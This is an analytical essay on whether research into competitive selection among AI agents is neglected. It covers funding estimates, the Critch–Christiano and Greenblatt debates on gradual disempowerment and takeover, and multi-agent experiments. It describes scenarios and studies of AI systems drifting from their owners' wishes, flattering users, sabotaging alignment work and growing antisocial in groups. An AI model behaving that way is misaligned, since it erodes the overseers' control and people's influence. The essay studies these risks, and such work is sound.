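Ten million dollars is about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026. The actual share that goes to multi-agent work could be higher or lower. The partners may award less than the $10 million maximum. If they spread the full amount over two years, it comes to $5 million a year, or 0.3%. Schmidt Sciences pays for large multi-year projects one year at a time and doesn't guarantee the later payments.

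Much less than that would go to work on selection. Most of the topics concern what happens when existing agents negotiate, trade or attack each other, and these interactions may last minutes. A proposal to run a simulated marketplace through fifty rounds of replacement and see which agents remain would fit the first or second topic well, but the call doesn't require anyone to propose one.

Total funding could exceed the call's $10 million, because other funders support similar work. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work the agency funds separately under its Scaling Trust programme, which is about secure coordination between agents. The Foresight Institute's *Safe multi agent scenarios* invites proposals on deception, collusion and cooperation among AI systems. The percentage also compares mismatched totals. Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA are not among Manifund's 13 funders, so part of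 the $10 million is not included in the $1.85 billion.

### Grants closer to selection

The clearest grants are those to ACS, the group behind the gradual disempowerment paper. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $58,000 for the group in the second half of 2023, $64,000 in 2024, $706,000 in 2025 and $1.58 million in 2026, which is 27 times the 2023 amount. The 2025 and 2026 totals include $306,000 and $228,000, respectively, that the fund lists as separate additions. All the grants are for general support, so ACS can spend them on any of its research.

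Even at this fund, ACS receives only 2.5% of the money recommended in the main 2026 round. The same round included $362,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, $108,000 for the small research group Modeling Cooperation and $90,000 for the company Softmax.

Forethought is better funded but works mostly on other topics. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for 16 if it could expand. Either staff size is well above the 8 people in the earlier count. For 2026, Forethought planned to work on the character of AI systems, AI-enabled coups, deals with AI systems, the governance of space, and what a near-best future would require. Selection is not on the list, although research on what character an AI system should have could easily lead to asking whether agents with that character would survive competition.

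Macroscopic could matter more than any of these. It aims to reduce the risk of conflict, for example through cooperative AI, prevent catastrophic misuse, and improve the welfare of AI systems, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. It gave about $30 million in 2025 across all its causes. In 2021, under an earlier name, it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. The $15 million would have been $3 million a year if spread evenly over five years. It is unknown how much of the new $100 million will go to cooperation among AI systems. The only AI programme listed on Macroscopic's staff page is AI governance.

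The Cooperative AI Foundation at least has a suitable time horizon. It prioritizes improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support. Few funders commit to looking that far ahead, and those that expect decisive events within three years have less reason to.

Two new funds list related subjects among their priorities. The main focus of the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August, includes "post-AGI governance", or how to run a society in which AI can do most of what people do. Manifund expects the fund to give $4 million in 2026, but the fund started with about $0.9 million and had published no grants by November. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund. Its six named subjects include power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development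 and social behaviour. If the fund divided its money equally among the six, each would get between €1 million and €3 million a year.

The table below combines this information. The second column gives figures that the funders and recipients have published or that Manifund has estimated. The guesses use the middle and narrow boundaries from the headcount.

| Source of money | Amount for all purposes | Middle boundary, $m a year (guess) | Narrow boundary, $m a year (guess) |
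|---|---|---|---|
| The June call | up to $10m over 1–2 years | 5–10 | 0–1 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, to ACS | $1.58m | 1–1.6 | 0.3–0.9 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, to the three smaller recipients | $0.56m | 0.3–0.6 | 0–0.1 |
| Forethought's donors | $4.1m–5.1m | 1–3 | 0–1 |
| Macroscopic and the Cooperative AI Foundation | up to $100m | 3–20 | 0–1 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4m | 0–1 | 0–0.3 |
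| GTR AI Safety Fund | €7m–17m a year | 0–3 | 0–0.5 |
| Everyone else | unknown | 2–20 | 0–2 |
| **Total** | | **12–59** | **0.3–7** |

On these guesses, the middle field gets between 0.7% and 3% of the 2026 total, and the narrow field gets less than 0.4%. The high estimate for the middle field is $59 million, of which $40 million comes from two rows, Macroscopic and "everyone else". Knowing how Macroscopic divides its budget would improve the estimate more than anything else here.

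The headcounts provide a rough check on the ranges in the table. Forethought's budget is about $317,000 per full-time person. At that rate, the 29 to 100 people inside the middle boundary would cost $9 million to $32 million a year, and the 2 to 15 inside the narrow one would cost $0.6 million to $5 million. Both ranges overlap with those in the table. This is only weak support for the table, because university researchers usually cost less than $317,000 a year and those at laboratories that train large models cost more.

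Research on selection looks even more neglected when measured in dollars than in people. Part of that difference is misleading, because the larger field's total includes funding for several years of future work and a lot of computing, while spending on selection research goes mostly to salaries. Headcounts are a better measure of how many people work on each problem.

### Is money or people the tighter limit?

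At Forethought's cost per person, $1.85 billion would employ about 5,800 researchers for a year, about five times the 1,100 in McAleese's count. The money is also growing faster than the workforce. It is therefore unsurprising that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, said in its May hiring post that its biggest bottleneck was people rather than funding. In September, it said the field had more promising projects than people to work on them.

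The organisation is particularly short of grantmakers, the staff who find and assess projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from its AI teams in May, estimated that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million to projects in the first year. Without that recruit, it argued, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

These are job adverts, so their writers have a reason to stress the shortage. A commenter who had helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants found the claim puzzling. The commenter named five established organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each absorb another $10 million, and asked why a much larger funder would need more staff before it could spend its money if part-time recruits at one fund could find such opportunities in a month or two.

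The reply gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might want donors other than Coefficient Giving, or its next project might do some good but not enough to justify the cost. It might have received a grant too recently for anyone to look again, or be waiting in the queue. According to the reply, answering applications is fairly quick, but "active grantmaking", in which staff identify a gap, design an organisation to fill it and find a founder, takes far more time per dollar.

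Research on long-run selection among AI agents has hardly any established organisations that could take another $10 million, so funding it would mostly require slow grantmaking. A busy grantmaker can move more money by renewing a large grant to an organisation that already works on acute risks. The field could therefore stay small even if every grantmaker thought it worthwhile.

A lack of money still limits some people. In late 2025 Forethought said it might have to hire fewer researchers than it thought best for lack of funds, despite having strong applicants. According to Manifund, a small open round run by grantmaking.ai drew 581 applications and funded 33 of them with $1 million. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Some may have found money elsewhere, and endorsement by one reviewer is not a high bar. But a newcomer with an unusual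 idea and no reputation can still lack $30,000, even though the field has more than $1 billion.

For selection as a whole, money seems to be less of a constraint than finding the right people. Doubling a narrow field of 5 to 10 people would cost roughly $1.6 million to $3.2 million a year, which is at most 0.2% of the 2026 total and far less than one new grantmaker is expected to distribute. It would be harder to find another 5 to 10 people with a good research plan, and someone with the time and knowledge to judge it. The June call will provide some evidence. If the partners receive plenty of good proposals on long-run competition and run out of money, funding was the constraint, but if few researchers propose such work, more money alone would not have helped.

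The 1/N rule for neglectedness can give a small field a very high value per extra dollar, but that value is right only if the dollar buys research. Where suitable researchers are scarce, a donor's next $300,000 may raise salaries or sit unspent, while one capable researcher who moves into the field adds a full person's work. The case for working on selection is therefore stronger for a person with the right skills than for a donor with no particular grant in mind.

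### Wealth from AI companies

The sums could soon become much larger. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). If donors spend a tenth of that each year, annual spending would be nearly $40 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, but said that he had "basically no idea" how much would come to his own organisation. The estimate covers every charitable cause, but 5% of the annual spending would be enough to double AI safety's 2026 total.

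When Berger gave the interview, the money still depended on both companies going public as planned, and shares can fall before their owners donate them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A crash in AI shares would cut the budgets of the people who check AI systems, even if the systems were no safer.

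The dependence is especially uncomfortable for work on selection because much of that work concerns whether competition between AI developers should be slowed or restricted, and restrictions could reduce the value of the donors' shares. Some funders have tried to protect their independence. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, by default give away any equity they acquire by investing in AI and biosecurity companies. Macroscopic, which has funded cooperative AI the longest, was an early investor in Anthropic.

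If funding for selection and for acute risks both grew tenfold, selection would be just as neglected relative to acute risks as it is now. The evidence so far is mixed on whether selection's share is growing. Between 2025 and 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for ACS rose 2.2-fold, faster than the fund's total giving but more slowly than Manifund's total for AI safety, which rose 3.3-fold. New donors are likely to rely on existing advisers and to start with organisations that can absorb large grants, which would favour the larger field. But a few million dollars a year is a small sum to someone with Anthropic shares, and a single donor who cared about selection could double the narrow field's budget if there were researchers to hire.

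## Would success at aligning individual AI systems already solve the problem?

Many of the 1,100 people in the AI safety count work on aligning single AI systems. If their success would also prevent selection from causing harm, another specialist in selection would add little, however few specialists there are. AI safety researchers have argued about whether it would since at least 2020, mostly in long comment threads.

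### Critch's scores

In November 2020 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, rated ten areas of AI research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. By existential safety he means preventing AI from posing risks as morally serious as human extinction. He scored each area out of ten for helpfulness, educational value and neglect, and calls all the scores "entirely subjective". Helpfulness is how much new contributions would reduce those risks, given that people with other aims will also use the results. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about such risks would learn by working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed, which he scored for 2015 and 2020 and forecast for 2030.

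| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Preference learning, a central part of alignment, is research on how to represent what people want in a form an AI system can act on. Critch gives it the lowest mark for helpfulness because advertisers and product companies already have good reason to pay for it. He says much the same of alignment in general. Better alignment lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them.

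Critch rates multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, hardly any higher. Although he expects most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries to come from the complicated behaviour of many agents together, he thinks companies will use the research mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He also thinks machines that learn to cooperate with each other may use the skill to exclude people. So although this area sounds closest to selection among AI agents, he thinks work in it is a good way to learn about the problem but unlikely to solve it.

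He gives his high marks to research that would help governments make and enforce rules. Computational social choice designs algorithms that turn many people's views into a group decision. Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do. If the technique needed to meet some public demand is ten years away, a company can say that nobody knows how to comply, and legislators tend to believe it. The excuse is weaker once researchers have published a method.

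These neglect scores cannot be used in the 1/N formula, because an area with thousands of researchers can still score highly. Critch gave human–robot interaction 4/10 for 2020 because he would like the whole field of AI to move into it, and says he would have given it about 3/10 if he had judged it by how small it was. He also forecast that multi-agent learning will not be neglected at all by 2030. This is hard to check, because the $10 million call suggests that funders still see gaps in the safety part of the field, but his score covers the whole field.

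### Disasters that no single agent controls

In March 2021, Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gave several concrete stories of how well-behaved systems could together cause a catastrophe, which the 2020 post had not done. In the main one, technology companies sell software that recommends profitable management decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that hold back fall behind, so the rest automate too. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because they can close deals faster, and within a few years they need no human workers. They sell people so many cheap goods that it is almost impossible to show in court that they do any harm, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human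 survival, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run short.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to keep up. In the latter version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or decline. Every version ends the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach its result no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

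These stories describe competitive pressure to produce, which is selection among organisations. Repairing or shutting down one company's AI system does not stop this pressure, because another company takes over the role. Critch therefore thinks we probably need both agents that strongly prefer not to push people aside and less intense competition between the organisations that use them.

### Christiano's reply

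The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered in the comments that good single-system alignment would basically prevent these stories. He accepted that competition makes firms automate and reinvest, including firms whose AI systems faithfully serve their shareholders. But the shareholders would still own the proceeds and would want to spend them on food and oxygen when these ran short. Christiano could not see at what point a faithful system would stop them from doing so. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the systems in the stories were misaligned with their owners in the ordinary way.

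In Critch's answer, an automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly, and the board corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer of them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the members' wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards have done the same. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they fail to agree to do so.

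In Christiano's view, a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want is clearly misaligned, and preventing this is exactly what alignment research is for. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and doubts that anyone will achieve it perfectly. In the 2020 post, he calculated that to be even 55% sure that a million AI operations will all avoid some disaster, one has to be 99.99994% sure of each. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that a single failure is enough to cause the disaster. If people or other systems catch most failures in time, the required reliability is much lower.

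They also disagreed about how quickly anyone who spends resources on human welfare would fall behind competitors. Christiano supposed that people on average reinvest 99% of their income and one person reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the loss is even smaller, about a third. At that rate, the economy would have to grow by a factor of about 10⁵¹ before one group led the other by 117 to one, the lead that lax agents gained in only fifty rounds in the earlier invented example. The two results, neither of which is a measurement, differ so much because the lax agents' lead grew by 10% a round, while the wealth of the person who reinvests 95% grows only 4% more slowly than average.

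Critch agreed that keeping people alive would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years, when a ruthless subculture within one country might make that country more productive, and its rivals might copy the subculture to keep up. Christiano asked why the ruthless group would be better at gaining influence, given that people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. He asked for a concrete case, such as how the American and Chinese makers of some product would come to cooperate against the interests of both countries. The thread ended without an example that satisfied him.

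Even if alignment leaves a coordination problem, multi-agent AI may not be the best thing for the next researcher to study. Christiano thinks reasonably aligned AI systems will have much the same difficulties cooperating as people do, so he expects more from improving existing institutions and closely studying their actual failures than from multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch thinks AI systems pose a new kind of coordination problem and that technical inventions can change how people cooperate. His example was smart contracts, which are agreements that software enforces automatically. Critch had rated the helpfulness of multi-agent reinforcement learning at only 2/10, so the two disagree mostly about social choice. If Christiano is right, many lawyers, diplomats and political scientists also do work that bears on selection, and the field is much larger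 than a count of AI researchers suggests.

### Where the next researcher should go

Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, gave a political version of Christiano's argument. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. Shulman argued that a handful of governments could therefore impose a slowdown on everyone else. Governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than avoiding their own extinction. If each government had a very capable, honest AI adviser, its leaders would be told that unrestrained competition was about to kill them. Shulman concluded that aligning individual systems reasonably well would remove a large majority of the risk.

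Critch, by contrast, gave at least a 10% chance this century to an involuntary extinction that follows when two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single system or group. Both his and Shulman's estimates were personal judgements that weren't based on a model.

Even if alignment removes a large majority of the risk, the remainder matters when far fewer people work on selection than on alignment. Suppose that successful alignment removes 80% of the harm from selection. If 50 people work on selection, the advantage of the next recruit there over one in alignment falls from 22-fold to 4.4-fold. It disappears only if alignment removes more than about 95% of the harm. An analyst should also multiply this advantage by the chance that alignment succeeds, because work on later selection is wasted if an early takeover happens first.

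Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the exchange, thought the Production Web story was plausible only if both alignment and coordination failed. He judged that, all else equal, technical work on alignment did more good at the margin than technical work on coordination. But he expected this difference to matter less for any particular person than which subject interested them more.

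Critch agreed enthusiastically with the last point. He said his only objection was that nearly everyone who worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation, and that he was not asking anyone to leave alignment. Shah later wrote that Critch had persuaded him that it was not very important to settle which was better at the margin. That is a fair conclusion for someone who can do only one of the two jobs well, but it is less useful to a funder who has to divide a budget between them.

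Critch also made an argument about neglectedness. Companies want products that follow instructions, so they will pay for alignment anyway. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. On this view, the 1,100 people in McAleese's count are only a fraction of those working on alignment, because the count omits most of the engineers who make commercial models more obedient. Christiano objected that this contradicts Critch's own story, in which companies adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable, so the commercial incentive evidently fails when it matters. Critch replied that companies will demand enough reliability to keep their competitive advantage, which may be much less than people need to stay in control. This is a reason to value research that raises reliability above the commercial standard,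 which some of the 1,100 already do.

### Honest advisers

The paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues reopened the dispute in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that if single-system alignment is solved, the problem will not be existential. He expects people to ask their AI systems what will happen under various ways of running a company or a country, and to reject any option if the honest forecast is that people will lose all power. Shareholders, board members and heads of government do not want to end up dead or powerless, so each has a selfish reason to keep control and to have an AI representative that protects it. If a few organisations go wrong regardless, the rest can take them to court. Greenblatt claims that ordinary self-interest and good advice, with hardly any need for cooperation, would leave at least some people in charge.

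One of the paper's authors objected that Greenblatt overestimated how much control individuals have even now. Most AI systems will serve companies and states, which look after people less well than they appear to. A prime minister or chief executive who tries to act against the institution's interests soon finds they have little freedom to do so. The author imagined a wise and honest adviser telling a citizen that only a massive reform of the government would prevent disempowerment, then explaining that it could not help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal.

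Another defender of the paper proposed a simple model in which two groups of people compete, each with its own AI system, and only the more powerful group survives. Group A tells its system to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B gives its system the same instruction but adds that the group's human members must stay in charge. The defender expected Group A to win, but its human members to lose control of the group.

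Greenblatt thought that B's extra condition would put it at almost no disadvantage if alignment were solved. B's system could pursue power just as A's would and decide later how to use the resources. It would have to keep B's people alive in the meantime, but feeding everyone on Earth costs only about 1% of the world's output. He also gave an example in which alignment is not yet solved. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and it spends one month on safety work that has an even chance of success. B then wins with its people in charge in 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6 of cases, compared with half if it had nothing extra to do.

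That is a heavy loss, but B suffers it only once. Greenblatt suggested that the real disagreement was over whether the loss from staying in control is one-off, as he expects, or permanent, as his opponents expect. The difference is decisive for selection, because an agent that loses ground once for its scruples starts a little behind and then keeps pace, while one that loses ground in every round falls behind exponentially, even if each loss is small. Research that measured whether the loss recurs, and how large it is, would do more to settle the disagreement than another exchange of scenarios.

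Greenblatt's position is also narrower than it may seem. He allows that people might use AI to seize power, that war might kill a great many people, and that good advice may not solve problems that require coordination. When another commenter pressed him on unemployment, he conceded that everyone might lose their job, and defended only the claim that some people could stay in control and cheaply keep the others alive. He also thought that a lasting cost of alignment would more plausibly lead to value drift than to the gradual disempowerment the paper describes. An analyst could accept all of this and still worry about selection, since a few people can keep control of the agents while competition changes what those people want and which of them remain.

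### Do collective problems get easier as everyone gets smarter?

One of the researchers who wrote the disempowerment paper later said that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Whether they would fail depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent at the same time, and the researcher was not certain which would happen.

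The main example is an arms race between small states, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, but they might also race to make irreversible commitments first, or a less sophisticated diplomat might refuse a complicated treaty for fear of a hidden trap. In another example, monkeys in a valuable forest next to a city have human representatives who sincerely plead for them. Although the representatives understand exactly what is happening and give honest, correct advice, they earn less than people who work for themselves, so they lose influence. The monkeys still end up having to sell the forest and cannot pay the rent.

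There are good reasons to expect intelligence to improve cooperation. Intelligent negotiators can forecast a disaster earlier, find deals that people would miss and check whether others are keeping their promises. Kosoy suggested in 2021 that uncooperative AI systems would have reason to become cooperative if they saw even a small chance that the others would do the same. But intelligence does not change what each party gains by cheating, and it helps cheaters as well as inspectors. Faster systems also leave less time to reach agreement. On balance, intelligence probably helps most where a few large parties can make binding commitments, as with the handful of governments Shulman describes, and least where thousands of anonymous firms compete.

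Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment does not compose. If researchers still have to check a group's behaviour separately when every system in it is aligned, then aligning the individual systems does not guarantee an aligned group. The same problem arises when groups of AI systems deal with companies and governments. The logic is sound, but Christiano and Greenblatt are making a prediction about how people behave, which is that aligned systems would warn their owners and the owners would act. They do not claim that a group of aligned systems must itself be aligned.

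### Experiments on groups of AI agents

Some recent experiments have tested whether groups of well-behaved models behave well. Großmann reports that Shen and colleagues (2026) built multi-agent organisations from models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The organisations' solutions to business problems met the business goals better than those of single models, but followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a similar result from a much simpler task, in which language models had to agree on a word and some groups settled on the one their members had initially disfavoured.

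Großmann points out that none of the experiments he reviews shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they met, so a critic can say that better alignment would have prevented the results. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) is weaker evidence still, because its agents were aligned only by instructions in their prompts. It ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages and found that a larger share of "aligned" agents made groups behave better in English and worse in Japanese.

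Competition may also change the agents themselves. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that ordinary language-model agents picked up antisocial traits after playing competitive games, and more so when their opponents were malicious. If this also happens outside the laboratory, an agent that was well aligned at release could be less aligned months later.

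These studies look at what a group does, not at which of its members other people copy. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying selection in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games. Half the prompts asked for strategies that put the group first, and half for strategies that put the player first. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program. There were 512 strategies for each combination of model, prompt type and game, for a total of 9,216 programs.

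In one of the games, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a common pool, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player gets two units a round, and if nobody does, each gets one. In a group of four, a player who stops contributing gains half a unit at the others' expense. In a group of 64, the gain is 0.97 units, because almost none of a player's own contribution comes back. The other two games involve preventing a shared disaster and harvesting from a resource that regrows.

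Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant. In every generation the assistants played four games of 20 rounds. Each user then looked at a random other user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The selection pressure was moderate, because even the largest possible difference in earnings gave only a 73% chance of copying, compared with 50% for no difference. In the larger groups the population still ended up mostly selfish and poor.

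Every assistant in this experiment did roughly what its user asked, so it is a fair illustration of how obedient agents can produce a result that nobody wants. But it is poor evidence against Greenblatt, because the players were anonymous and could not communicate, nobody could propose a rule or punish a cheat, and no adviser told the users where their copying was leading. Willis and colleagues say the simulation shows which outcomes selection pushes towards, not how long a real population would take to reach them. They also used small, cheap models at a low reasoning setting, so the experiment does not show whether smarter agents would do better.

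Greater intelligence could even make outcomes worse in games like these. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested language models in a game where players contribute money to avert a shared loss. Most models gave roughly their fair share at every level of risk, even zero. They seem to have cooperated by default, without calculating what their contributions would achieve. A model that calculated more carefully would stop contributing when there was no risk, but it might also hold back when it could leave others to pay.

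The outcome also depends on which model the agents are built on. In an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game of giving over ten generations. The half that earned more survived each generation and advised the newcomers. According to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. So selection does not always favour selfishness, at least where survivors can pass on what they have learned.

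But those changes may not all be due to selection. When a language model rewrites a strategy for the next generation, it may make the strategy kinder or harsher whether or not the strategy earned anything. The full Price equation has a separate term for such changes in copying:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Δz is the average difference between an individual's trait and that of its copies, and E is the average over all individuals. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* deals with this by adding a neutral condition, in which success does not affect who gets copied. The covariance is then zero on average, so any steady trend must come from the copying. An experimenter who also wanted to test the claim about honest advisers would have to keep that control, give the simulated users accurate forecasts of where the competition was heading, and let them vote on binding rules.

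## Can the problem wait for later people and better AI?

Even if aligning individual AI systems does not stop harmful selection, people could later use those systems to work on the problem. Selection takes many rounds to cause serious harm, and by then AI may be able to do far more research than the few dozen people near the subject can do today. Analysts who expect this favour deferral, or leaving a problem to later people or more capable AI systems. They would have the next recruit work on dangers that may arise before that help is available.

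### Davidson's case for waiting

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson, who also studies how small groups could use AI to stage coups, argues that gradual disempowerment would leave time to respond. By the time a takeover or a coup becomes apparent, he argues, it may be too late, and the AI systems or people behind it will fight any resistance. He argues that people would understand gradual disempowerment much better once it had begun, and that they could use powerful AI against it, as long as that AI was not sabotaging them. If everybody stood to lose all their influence, they would also have a strong reason to act.

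Davidson also considers scenarios in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved technical alignment. He guesses that these are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. His guess covers only those scenarios. If a few owners and officials stay in charge while everyone else loses influence, he counts that as power concentration. If the AI systems are somewhat misaligned, he treats that as a separate threat worth some thought. Selection among AI agents can do harm in both of these cases, for example by favouring agents that flatter their users, so an analyst cannot use this guess to discount the danger from selection by a factor of ten.

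He builds a misalignment scenario to test his own view. About 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell agents that do not seek power but partly follow their own preferences. These agents are profitable, so people adopt ideologies that excuse them, and eventually more than 99% of what the agents produce goes to things that no human values. Davidson found the scenario coherent but thought cultural change on that scale unlikely, partly because it usually happens as older generations die, and people may soon live much longer. One reply was that old people lose most of their influence well before they die.

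Davidson's main reason for doubting the story is also a reason to defer the work. Partial misalignment may not last, because millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, would spend years trying to fix it. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, the better-aligned systems that resulted would do even better work, leaving less misalignment for selection to act on. If they made no progress because they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. But Davidson also says the effort could fail, because alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable and competition might shrink the share of effort devoted to it.

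### Would people notice in time?

The case for waiting assumes that people will see the problem coming. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control over military systems could shrink in steps so small that nobody notices until it is gone. The paper suggests long-running studies to catch the trend early, which would need a baseline from before the trend began.

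Something similar has happened on a small scale in medicine. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes clinicians who plan cancer radiotherapy with AI. The AI saved time, but some staff began to defer to it against their own judgement, and one physicist reported self-doubt even when disagreeing with it. A hospital administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" Good results had given the hospital no reason to look for a problem, although the researchers found one when they looked. This evidence covers only fading skills in one field.

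People may also notice the problem and still not act. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, compared humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Another co-author gave the example of the British monarchy in the comments on Davidson's post. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it.

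A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way because they had seen what happened to those who refused. That makes the monarchy a poor example of an unnoticed decline. Its loss of power was closer to a series of takeovers, which Davidson already considers urgent.

In the same discussion, Davidson agreed that gradual disempowerment will be worth working on while it is happening. One of the paper's authors claims that it already is, and points to the race between AI developers. Companies in that race do take risks they might prefer to avoid, but this hardly shows that people in general have lost influence. The disagreement suggests that waiting would be difficult in practice, because people haven't agreed on what would count as the start of disempowerment.

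### Counting labour that has not arrived yet

In *Neglectedness should account for AI labour*, strawberry calm, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that estimates of neglectedness should count all the effort a problem would otherwise receive, including future work by AI. For example, hardly anyone works on infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of good, but a philosopher who takes it up today changes little if AI systems will solve it anyway. strawberry calm suggests replacing "neglected" with "non-puntable", meaning that people cannot leave the problem until later.

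Suppose 50 people work on selection for some period, and AI systems then do the work of 5,000 people (an invented figure) for an equally long period. Under logarithmic returns, one more person in the first period is worth a/50 if the AI labour never arrives. If it does arrive, total effort is 5,050 and the extra person is worth a/5,050, which is 101 times less.

The comparison with the 1,100 people in AI safety then depends on how much AI labour helps them. If it comes too late to help against an acute catastrophe, one more person does 4.6 times as much good in AI safety as in work on selection. If it comes in time for both problems and multiplies the work on each by the same factor, work on selection keeps its 22-fold advantage. Future AI labour therefore counts against work on selection only to the extent that Davidson is right about timing.

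Now suppose that governments or companies will soon settle the rules under which agents compete, and that nobody will be able to reopen the decision. If they settle the rules before the AI labour arrives, only the work of the first 50 people can influence them, and one more person is again worth a/50. If p is the chance that this window closes first, the expected value of one more person is

a × [p/50 + (1 − p)/5,050]

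| Chance that the window closes first | Value of one more person, as a share of a/50 | Value relative to one more person in the field of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.22 times |
| 1% | 2% | 0.44 times |
| 10% | 11% | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 50% | 11 times |
| 100% | 100% | 22 times |

In the right-hand column, scale and tractability are equal and no AI labour arrives in time for the acute risk. Even then, the smaller field comes out ahead if the window has more than about a 3.6% chance of closing first. Few people could say with confidence whether the true chance is 1% or 10%, and the smaller field comes out ahead at 10% but not at 1%. The table also treats an early decision as settling the whole problem. If it would settle only a tenth, the threshold rises to roughly 36%.

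### Four reasons a problem might not wait

strawberry calm lists four features that make a problem worth working on before the AI labour arrives:

- It has a deadline. Safety tests before a model's release, for instance, have to be finished by the launch date.
- People need the solution before AI reaches some level of capability. Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be necessary for using human-level AI safely, so human-level AI cannot be expected to invent it.
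- AI does the work badly, or people do not trust it with the work. The example is macrostrategy, the study of which large problems matter most.
- Nobody will assign AI to the problem, perhaps because it is obscure or taboo, or because a solution would go against the interests of AI developers.

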